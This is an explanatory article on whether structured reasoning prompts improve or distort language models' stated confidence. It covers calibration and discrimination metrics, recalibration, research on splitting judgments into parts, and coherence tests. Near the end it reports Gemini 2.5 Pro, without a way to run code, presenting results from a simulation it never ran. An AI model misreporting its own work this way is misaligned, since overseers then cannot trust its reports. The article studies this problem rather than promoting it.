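# Does structured reasoning scaffolding improve or distort language model calibration?

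## Calibration, discrimination and what counts as a scaffold

A language model's *stated confidence* is the probability, given in its own words or numbers, that its answer is right. For example, a model given a trivia question and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 may reply "Canberra, 95". An *overseer*, the person or system that decides whether to accept, check or reject a model's work, can easily ask for this figure without access to the model's internals. The figure is often too high. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four models trained to reason at length and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even on wrong answers.

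A *scaffold* is any structure imposed on how a model works towards an answer. Examples include an instruction to think step by step, a program that breaks a question into parts and puts each part to the model separately, and a second pass in which the model looks for faults in its first answer. Developers adopted most of these methods to get more answers right. Whether they also make the model's stated confidence more trustworthy has no single answer, because a scaffold can change how often the model is right, how confident it is overall, and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A single headline figure easily mixes up these three effects.

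A scaffold can reduce calibration error by raising accuracy, without making confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong. If a model states 90% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, a scaffold that raises accuracy to 80% and leaves confidence unchanged cuts the gap from 30 points to 10, but confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. Something close to this happens in practice. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small open models on two multiple-choice tests and found median stated confidence between 80% and 100% for every model on both. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to a confidence level that hardly changed. Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern across five benchmarks, with calibration error rising almost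 in step with falling accuracy for three of their four models.

### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single right or wrong answer can neither confirm nor refute a stated confidence of 70%.

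The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are right and conf_b their mean stated confidence. A perfect ECE is zero. *Overconfidence* is a cruder measure, equal to mean stated confidence minus accuracy over the whole set when that difference is positive. Overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another cancel in the overall difference, but both add to ECE.

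A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a model gives 72% to fifty answers, of which 31 are right, and 78% to another fifty, of which 44 are right. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.10. If a single bin covers 70% to 80%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75% and the ECE is zero. ECE can also be low because the questions are easy, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A model that is right 96% of the time and always states 99% has an ECE of 0.03, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

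The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score for stating c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest at c = p, so overstating or understating the probability worsens the score on average.

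Murphy showed in 1973, for weather forecasts, that the Brier score splits into separate terms. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, apply the split to model forecasts. For stated confidence in answers, with A as the overall accuracy, it reads:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-A)^2}_{\text{refinement}}+\underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

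The calibration term is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin instead of taking the absolute value. Refinement grows as the bins differ more in accuracy, meaning that confidence better separates answers that are likely right from those that are likely wrong. It has a minus sign because it improves the score, and lower Brier scores are better. With wide bins, the terms do not add up exactly to the Brier score, since the formula treats all confidences in a bin as equal to their average. As Siegert explains in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, the calibration term equals the improvement in Brier score from replacing each stated confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin.

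Separating calibration from refinement shows differences that the total score doesn't. In Bosse and colleagues' forecasting test, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly better calibration term than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but its refinement was worse (0.067 against 0.076), and so was its overall score as a result.

The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. In forecasting, the base rate is the frequency of the events, which no change to the model can alter. In question answering, the event is that the model's answer is right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts the uncertainty term from 0.24 to 0.09. A scaffold can therefore improve a Brier score on trivia or mathematics without changing either of the terms that concern confidence.

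### Measuring discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of prompts for eliciting confidence, treats it as a separate task called failure prediction. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

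Ties matter a good deal for language models because their stated confidences cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three models and found that most stated confidences fell on a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 50%. When nearly every answer gets 90% or 95%, most pairs of answers tie or nearly tie, which leaves little difference in confidence for AUROC to measure.

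Discrimination is also independent of accuracy. Shen's most accurate Gemma model answered 89.2% of grade-school science questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509. The two can even move in opposite directions. *VERDI* (2026) describes a method in which a model acting as a judge works through small checks instead of giving one overall verdict. On one criterion, stricter checks lowered the judge's agreement with human labels from 95.6% to 82.1% but raised AUROC by 0.07. The paper attributes the drop in agreement to outdated labels.

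A high AUROC is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a model can achieve much of it by recognising hard questions. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that one saved version of a model answered correctly and another answered wrongly, so the difficulty of the question could not explain why one answer was right and the other wrong. For one 8-billion-parameter model on quiz questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to producing its answer, rather than a figure it stated. The AUROC was 0.886 over all questions and 0.760 on those that one version answered correctly and another wrongly.

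### A hundred answers, four ways of being confident

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The table gives four sets of confidences it might have stated for those same answers. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row.

| Case | Stated confidence | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
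| (b) | 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| (c) | 90% on fifty (45 right), 30% on fifty (15 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| (d) | 99% and 80% on the same two groups | about 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The AUROC in (c) comes from counting pairs. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 30%. Another 750 pairs are ties, each counted as half, which adds 375. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. Changing 90% and 30% to 99% and 80% doesn't alter any of these comparisons, so (d) has the same AUROC.

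The flat 60% in (b) has the same ECE as (c), but only (c) helps an overseer who wants to check the doubtful half of the answers. Checking the fifty low-confidence answers in (c) catches 35 of the 40 errors. Case (d) would help just as much if the overseer looked only at the order of the confidences. Yet its ECE is as bad as that of the flat 90%, and its Brier score is worse than that of the flat 60%. Someone choosing a prompt by either measure alone would therefore pick (b) over (d), even though only (d) helps the overseer find errors.

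Moving from (a) to (b) is a *uniform shift*, in which confidence drops by 30 points on right and wrong answers alike. This eliminates calibration error but adds no information about which answers are wrong. Moving from (b) to (c) does add that information. Mean confidence stays at 60%, but average confidence rises to 75% on right answers and falls to 37.5% on wrong ones.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, turn this distinction into a test for scaffolds. They measure separately how much a changed prompt lowers confidence on successes and on failures. For one of their three models, an instruction to look for faults produced a pure shift. The test should be read alongside AUROC, because a larger drop on failures can look like better error detection even when the ranking of answers hasn't changed. Going from (d) to (c), for example,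 lowers confidence by about 19 points on right answers and 45 on wrong ones without changing the ranking, so a fixed formula could have produced the whole effect.

### Recalibration by Platt scaling

*Recalibration* maps stated confidence to observed accuracy with a formula fitted on past answers. The most common version goes back to Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, who fitted an S-shaped curve to turn the raw scores of an older kind of classifier into probabilities. Applied to stated confidence, Platt scaling is a straight line on the scale of log-odds. The odds of a probability c are c/(1 − c), so 80% is 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. The recalibrated confidence ĉ satisfies

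$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}=a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}+b$$

with the slope a and the intercept b chosen to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

For (d), the log-odds of 99% and 80% are 4.60 and 1.39. The groups are right 90% and 30% of the time, with log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85. The line through these points has slope 0.95 and intercept −2.16. It maps 99% to 90% and 80% to 30%, which turns (d) into (c) and lowers the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.15.

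The correction here comes mostly from the intercept. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the report on a forecasting system, shows that with the intercept at zero the formula reduces to cᵃ/(cᵃ + (1 − c)ᵃ). A slope above 1 then pushes probabilities away from 50% and a slope below 1 pulls them towards it, but no positive slope moves a probability across 50%, so slope alone can't bring the 80% group down to the 30% it needs. Shen found this limit in real models. A 1-billion-parameter model that was right on about a quarter of science questions had an ECE of 0.687. Scaling without an intercept reduced it to 0.262, while Platt scaling, with its intercept, reduced it to 0.030.

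No such formula can help (b), because all hundred answers start with the same confidence and the formula gives them all the same new one. More generally, a line with positive slope never changes which of two answers ranks higher, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Shen proves this, and his small science model illustrates it, with an excellent ECE after Platt scaling but an AUROC of 0.516. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather forecasts, where statistical correction can always repair reliability (their word for calibration) but can never improve resolution (their word for refinement).

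*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) contains a nearly pure example of (b). Platt scaling of one Llama model's weak confidence signal put its confidence in every answer between 56% and 61%. Most papers would present the resulting ECE of 0.021 as a success, but AUROC fell from 0.510 to 0.481. A strictly increasing formula cannot lower AUROC, so the fitted slope may have been negative, which can easily happen when there is almost no signal to fit. Training can have a similar effect. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a model with a reward that included a Brier penalty, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its confidence among the few numbers it used most until the average was right.

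Recalibration needs few marked answers. *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a separate estimator of whether another model's answers are right, reports that recalibrating on about 100 marked answers cut the estimator's pooled ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. But a correction fitted on one kind of question does not transfer well to another. In Shen's tests, the best correction for a single model was close to none on science questions and very strong on questions built around common misconceptions. Estimates of the benefit can also be too high. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits its recalibration line on all forecasts but one and tests it on the one left out, but warns that other forecasts on the same question may remain in the fitting set.

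If a scaffold only shifts confidence, an overseer with a hundred graded answers of the same kind can get the same benefit by fitting a two-parameter recalibration, with no extra text for the model to generate. To offer more than recalibration, the scaffold has to improve AUROC or refinement. On a new kind of task with no graded answers, a shift in the right direction is still useful.

### The scaffolds in question

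Six scaffolds account for most of the experiments. The sample prompts below are typical one-line versions.

| Scaffold | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Work through this one step at a time, then give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100." |
| Several candidate answers | "List your four best guesses, with the probability that each is correct." |
| Confidence at each step | "Solve this in steps, and after every step say how sure you are of it." |
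| Sub-questions | "Write three to five smaller questions that bear on this one, answer each, then answer the original." |
| Checklist | "Before rating this solution, check: does it address the cause? Does it cover unusual inputs? Is anything unexplained?" |
| Fault-finding | "Assume this answer contains an error. Look for it, then say how likely the answer is to be correct." |

The same label can cover different procedures. Xiong and colleagues ask for a confidence at each step and multiply these to get the final figure, so five steps at 90% yield 59%. Mei and colleagues also ask for a confidence at each step, but their prompt doesn't call for multiplying them. Similarly, a model may write and answer sub-questions in a single reply, or a program may do the work in stages. In Bosse and colleagues' system, an agent (a model that can search the web and act over many steps) writes three to five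 sub-questions, a model researches and forecasts each one, and the results go into the material for the final forecast.

Whether the scaffold acts before or after the answer also matters. Step-by-step reasoning and sub-questions come before it, so they can change both accuracy and confidence, and the two effects are hard to separate. Fault-finding usually comes after. Mei and colleagues pass the first attempt to a fresh session of the model, ask for flaws in the reasoning, and request a new confidence but not a new answer. Accuracy therefore stays fixed, and any change in ECE must come from the confidence. They also vary the severity of the prompt. In one version they ask the model to reflect without hinting at errors, in another they ask for flaws, and in the harshest they ask for flaws and hide the model's first confidence.

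Checklists and fault-finding prompts overlap. Kaddour and colleagues assess a coding agent partway through its work using a short checklist, with items such as whether the agent has found the root cause and whether it shows signs of confusion. A checklist of only possible defects would be a fault-finding prompt with the faults named in advance.

### Built-in and prompted reasoning

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Older models wrote one mainly when a prompt asked for it. A *reasoning model* is trained to produce long chains of thought without being asked, typically by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. In its basic form, the reward depends only on correctness, so when the model's real chance of being right is 60%, stating 60% confidence is rewarded no more than stating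 95%.

A researcher can test step-by-step reasoning on an ordinary model by running the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step, because the answers without it lack the steps. A reasoning model produces long reasoning in both conditions, so the instruction only requests what the model already does. Mei and colleagues give this as the reason their four prompts (plain, step-by-step, confidence at each step, several guesses) performed about equally well on reasoning models. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning itself affects confidence.

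*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports two tests of that question. Qwen3, a family of open models, can run with extended reasoning on or off, and it was significantly better calibrated with the reasoning on. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the researchers showed them three examples of a reasoning model's slow, exploratory style and asked them to work in the same way. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from reasoning slowly rather than from anything peculiar to reasoning models. However, the three examples also convey a tone and a format, which might by themselves change the models' stated confidence. In models that always reason, researchers can vary only the amount of reasoning, and Mei and colleagues did this by giving the model a low, medium or high allowance of reasoning text.

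## What probability theory says about splitting a judgment into parts

In both the sub-question and step-by-step confidence methods, a model judges parts of a problem, and then the model or a program combines the judgments. Decision analysts recommended this approach, called *decomposition*, to people long before anyone tried it on language models. Probability theory determines how the probabilities of the parts must combine but not what they are, and small errors in them can produce a large error in the combined result.

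### Experiments with people

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, expected decomposition to help because people who work through the parts consider more factors and because errors in different parts tend to offset one another. They also thought a computer would combine the parts better than people do in their heads. Another advantage is that readers can check a written breakdown for omissions.

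One study tested whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate, using 151 business-school students. About half answered direct questions, such as how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a radio contest. The others estimated the area's population, the share of it in high school, the share of those students who took part and the number of cards each sent. The product of these four numbers was their estimate. In 13 comparisons, the decomposed estimates did worse once and significantly better nine times. The gains were largest where the students knew least. For US tobacco production, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. For the number of families in the country, the two methods did about equally well.

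In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that the benefit of splitting a judgment into parts depends heavily on the question. They put ten questions to 280 people and measured the factor by which a typical estimate was off, where 1 is exact and 10 means ten times too high or too low. Five of the ten questions show the range of results.

| Question | Correct answer | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, decomposed |
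|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or higher, and hurt on three of the four with small answers. The paper reports a median gain of about twentyfold on the large quantities, but it calculates this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain of about fourfold.

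People disagreed about each part of the immigration question as widely as about the total, so splitting it only gave them more chances to be wrong. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition suits quantities that are hard to judge directly but have parts that are easier to judge. The errors in the parts must also not tend in the same direction, because two parts that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high.

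These experiments measured how close estimates came to the truth, not how well calibrated they were. *Divide and conquer* (1993) measured both. Participants gave probability distributions for quantities from an almanac, either directly or by estimating their parts. Decomposition did not significantly change accuracy or calibration, but it reversed the bias. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with many true values above the 99th percentile participants gave, while decomposed estimates tended to be too high, with many true values below the 1st percentile.

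A more favourable result comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), in which business students judged the answers to 32 general-knowledge questions. For some judgments they used a related event B to split the probability of A:

$$P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid \text{not }B)$$

Suppose a storm has a 30% chance, and a flight is late 80% of the time in a storm and 20% otherwise. The chance of a late flight is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Judgments made this way were more repeatable and more accurate than direct ones, and less often too extreme. The formula helps explain this because it is a weighted average. Overstating the 80% by 10 points raises the answer by only 3 points, and overstating both conditional probabilities by 10 points raises it by 10. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps does not limit errors in this way.

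There is little evidence on whether multiplying probabilities improves yes-or-no forecasts. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a short review on an internet forum, found mostly studies of other kinds of splitting, such as separating a sales trend from its seasonal swings. It also quotes a warning from an earlier survey of forecasting research that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra judgments tire people out. One commenter on the review noted that people asked to decompose a forecast also think about it for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra effort. The same doubt applies to language models, since a decomposition prompt usually makes them write more.

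### Multiplying ten steps

Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has a true success probability of 90%. The plan then has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of success. If a model assigns 95% to each step, multiplying its estimates gives about 60%, so a 5-point error on each step produces a 25-point error for the plan.

The error grows this much only because the estimate for every step is wrong in the same direction. If the model instead states 85% or 95% at random for each step, the product still averages 0.35 and typically misses by about 6 points, because independent errors partly cancel. Overconfidence doesn't cancel this way because it affects every step in the same direction, and the measurements in the previous section showed that it is the usual error in language models.

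Independence of the steps is an assumption too. If one cause governs all ten, so that they succeed or fail together, the true chance is 0.90. The *chain rule* covers both cases. Writing Y₁ to Yₙ for the success of each step, it gives

$$P(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)=P(Y_1)\times P(Y_2\mid Y_1)\times\cdots\times P(Y_n\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{n-1})$$

The probability that every step succeeds is a product, in which each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If ten steps are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of success, every factor is 0.9. If the steps either all succeed or all fail, the first factor is still 0.9, but the other nine are 1.

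The wording of the prompt therefore matters. "How likely is step 4 to work?" and "If steps 1 to 3 have worked, how likely is step 4?" can have different answers, and only answers to the second kind can be multiplied. Success in the early steps is often a sign that the task is easy or the approach is sound, which should raise confidence in the later ones. A forecaster who doesn't make this adjustment gets a product that is too low. Yudkowsky and Gwern, both cited in the forum review, argue that decomposition reliably underestimates the probability of events.

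Without any knowledge of how the steps depend on one another, their individual probabilities pₖ determine only a range for the whole. Its ends are the *Fréchet bounds*:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k-(n-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\ \le\ \min_k p_k$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the probability that both succeed is between 0.80 and 0.90, so their product, 0.81, is off by at most 0.09. For ten such steps, the probability that all succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. It is 0 if each step fails in a different one of every ten attempts, because every attempt then includes a failure.

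### Calibrated steps and an uncalibrated whole

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still get a badly calibrated probability for the whole task by multiplying the step probabilities.

The proof uses a two-step task in which one fair coin decides both steps. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads. In the second, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in either version, so a stated confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But the true chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 in the first version and 0 in the second. No formula that uses only the two stated confidences can be right in both versions, because the confidences are the same and the right answers differ.

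What the confidences leave out, in the two-step case, is a single number, the correlation ρ between the two successes:

$$P(Y_1,Y_2)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For the coin, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, with ρ equal to 1 or −1. With more than two steps, correlations between pairs no longer settle the answer, but Lin and colleagues show that another set of correlations limits how far the product can stray. For each step k, they compare its overall success rate pₖ with qₖ, its success rate among attempts in which every earlier step succeeded. By the chain rule, the product of the q's is the true chance of success, R. One can turn the product of the p's into the product of the q's by swapping one factor at a time. Each swap changes the result by the difference qₖ − pₖ, multiplied by probabilities that are at most 1. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the differences:

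$$\Bigl|R-\prod_{k=1}^{n}p_k\Bigr|\le\sum_{k=2}^{n}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}}$$

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and success at all earlier steps. If every ρₖ is zero, the product is exact.

If the ten steps at 90% again have a weak correlation of 0.1 throughout, the difference between qₖ and pₖ is 1 point at the second step and about 3 points at the tenth, because dividing by Rₖ₋₁ magnifies it as flawless attempts become rarer. The true chance of success is 0.43 instead of 0.35, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.20. The bound is of little use on long tasks. In a representative case with 20 steps, Lin and colleagues found that it exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

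Positive correlation between steps makes the product of their confidences too low, so it can't explain a product far above the actual success rate. The likely explanation is overconfidence at the individual steps. In the example, a model that states 95% at each step gets a product of 0.60 when the true figure is 0.43. Stronger correlation would raise the true figure towards 0.60 and the two errors would cancel, so a product that matches the success rate doesn't prove that the steps are calibrated. This could happen in practice, since Lin and colleagues measured positive correlation in agents working through a text-based game.

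The coin example depends on judging each step by its own local goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. In the version where the steps need opposite faces of the coin, step 1 would then never succeed, and a stated probability of 50% would be wrong. Under this rule, multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole task by definition. However, nobody can observe such a success while the task is running, and estimating its probability is as hard as estimating the probability that the whole task succeeds.

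### Missing routes and listed sub-cases

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of success by one route, and any other route adds to the overall chance. If an agent can fall back on a second, independent plan with a 30% chance of success when the ten-step plan fails, its overall chance is 0.54 rather than 0.35. Retries also help. An agent that notices every failed step and recovers half of them with a second try has a 95% chance at each step instead of 90%, which raises its overall chance to 0.60. Lin and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to such agents, because it assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail.

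People are poor at spotting a route missing from a written list of steps, although writing the steps down ought to make this easier. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, and found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out. People also erred in the other direction, judging a kind of failure to be more important when its branch was presented as two.

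Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of this second effect. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against an alternative B is A's share of the total support:

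$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Replacing a general description with a list of its cases (*unpacking* it) usually adds support, because the list brings to mind cases that the general term did not. Suppose "died of natural causes" has support 3 and "died of unnatural causes" has support 1, so the judged probability of natural causes is 75%. If "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" has support 4, that probability rises to 80%, although the event is the same. Unpacking the alternative lowers it. If only unnatural causes are unpacked, and "accident, murder or another unnatural cause" has support 1.5, it falls from 75% to 67%.

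When people judge three or more exclusive cases one at a time, the probabilities typically add up to more than the probability they give the whole. This is called *subadditivity* because the whole is given less than the sum of its parts. Tversky and Koehler tested whether this happens only because people assume the researcher had a reason to mention each case. They had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates across digits still added up to more than 100%, even though a random digit gave people no hint about the answer.

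Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain subadditivity by random error alone. In their model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered instances, and misread each one with a small probability d. Misreadings add more to a rare event's count than they remove, so the average estimate of a true probability P is P + d − 2dP, which is closer to 50% than P is. If someone splits an event into n mutually exclusive cases and estimates each separately, the sum exceeds the estimate for the whole event by (n − 1)d on average. With d at 0.05, splitting an event into five cases adds 20 percentage points. Averaging repeated estimates doesn't remove this excess, because the errors bias the average too.

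The same formula also implies an error when a scaffold multiplies the probabilities of many steps. With d at 0.05, steps that truly have a 90% chance get an average estimate of 86%, and multiplying ten of those estimates gives 22% instead of 35%. The same kind of noise can therefore push a probability up when a scaffold adds many unlikely cases and down when it multiplies many likely steps.

Neither account fits all the evidence. Both predict that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% (*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*).

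### Coherence tests on language models

Probabilities that obey the rules of probability theory are *coherent*. Coherence is a weaker property than calibration, and a researcher can test it without knowing the outcomes. A model that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite passes the test that the two sum to 100%, but it may still be badly calibrated. An incoherent model must be wrong somewhere, because the true probabilities obey the rules.

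In an early test on language models, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. Zhu and Griffiths asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2) for the probabilities of each event and of several combinations, and the models had to reply with only a number. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. For example, the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold, should be zero.

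The totals departed from zero in the same pattern as people's do, depending on how many more probabilities the formula added than it subtracted. This would be expected if each judgment had a similar upward bias. Costello and Watts' noise and a tendency to pull every estimate towards a middling value would both produce this pattern, and the results can't be used to distinguish between them. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

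In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B gave consistent probabilities for future events, using questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 100%, a harder threshold could not be more likely than an easier one, and two wordings of the same question had to get the same probability. Failing any of these tests leaves a model open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair at the model's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

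When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade Taiwan and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when the question was worded as a death toll in "four figures". Support theory describes this same dependence on wording in people.

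The failure rate somewhat overstates the problem because the test counts any deviation as a failure, however small. Gemini gave a 50% chance to a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election and 55% to any other result, and that 105% total counts the same as its 123% total on Taiwan.

When earlier answers were available in the same conversation, failures dropped to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Part of this improvement may come from simply subtracting the earlier answer from 100%. A model that has already given 35% can give 65% for the opposite question without making a new estimate about Taiwan, and the two answers will be coherent even if the 35% was a poor estimate.

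Scaffolds that use sub-questions therefore face a trade-off. If a program sends each sub-question to a fresh session, the answers may contradict one another and the program has to reconcile them. Asking everything in one conversation avoids most contradictions, but a mistake in an early answer can carry over into later ones. MacGregor and Armstrong warned against this kind of shared error.

None of the three rules involves multiplication, so a model could pass every test and still treat ten linked steps as independent. Filbry and colleagues did test multiplication in another setting. They gave models all the necessary probabilities and asked them to identify an invented protein from experimental results. This requires Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed results if that candidate is correct, then rescales the products to add up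 to 1. In one worked case, Gemma gave the leading candidate 64% without extended reasoning and 97%, the correct figure, with it.

On a harder version that calls for numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning but no way to run code reported results from a simulation it had not run. It assigned a probability of 85% to a protein when the correct value was 26%. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and got 27%.

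## Experiments that vary the prompt on questions with known answers

Coherence tests can show that a model's probabilities contradict one another, but checking whether the probabilities are right requires questions with known answers. In the simplest design, researchers put the same questions to the same model several times and change only the prompt. One prompt might ask for an answer and a confidence, another might also ask for reasoning, and another might ask for several candidate answers. The researchers then mark the answers and compute accuracy, ECE and AUROC for each prompt. Any difference in these scores larger than chance must come from the prompt.

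It is harder to tell which part of the prompt is responsible, because a request for reasoning also changes the length and layout of the reply, and layout alone can matter. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on trivia questions with two prompts, neither of which asked for reasoning. ECE was 0.068 when the model gave its answer and a probability in a single reply, and 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second message. Other changes of wording make almost no difference. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a "confident" model, ECE was 0.274, compared with 0.281 when they told it that it was a "cautious" one.

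The choice of questions also limits the results. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option multiple-choice questions right, and a model can eliminate options, which an open question doesn't allow. Easy questions leave few errors to study. If a model gets 96% of 500 questions right, its AUROC depends on only 20 wrong answers.

### Several candidate answers

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They asked for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. They asked for multiple guesses because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Support theory predicts the same effect, since the list unpacks the alternatives.

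The table gives ECE with one guess and with four. Tian and colleagues define ECE with a squared gap, so these values aren't comparable with those in other papers.

| Model | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.068 → 0.054 | 0.234 → 0.065 | 0.389 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 → 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.056 | 0.350 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 → 0.075 | 0.265 → 0.151 | 0.440 → 0.372 |
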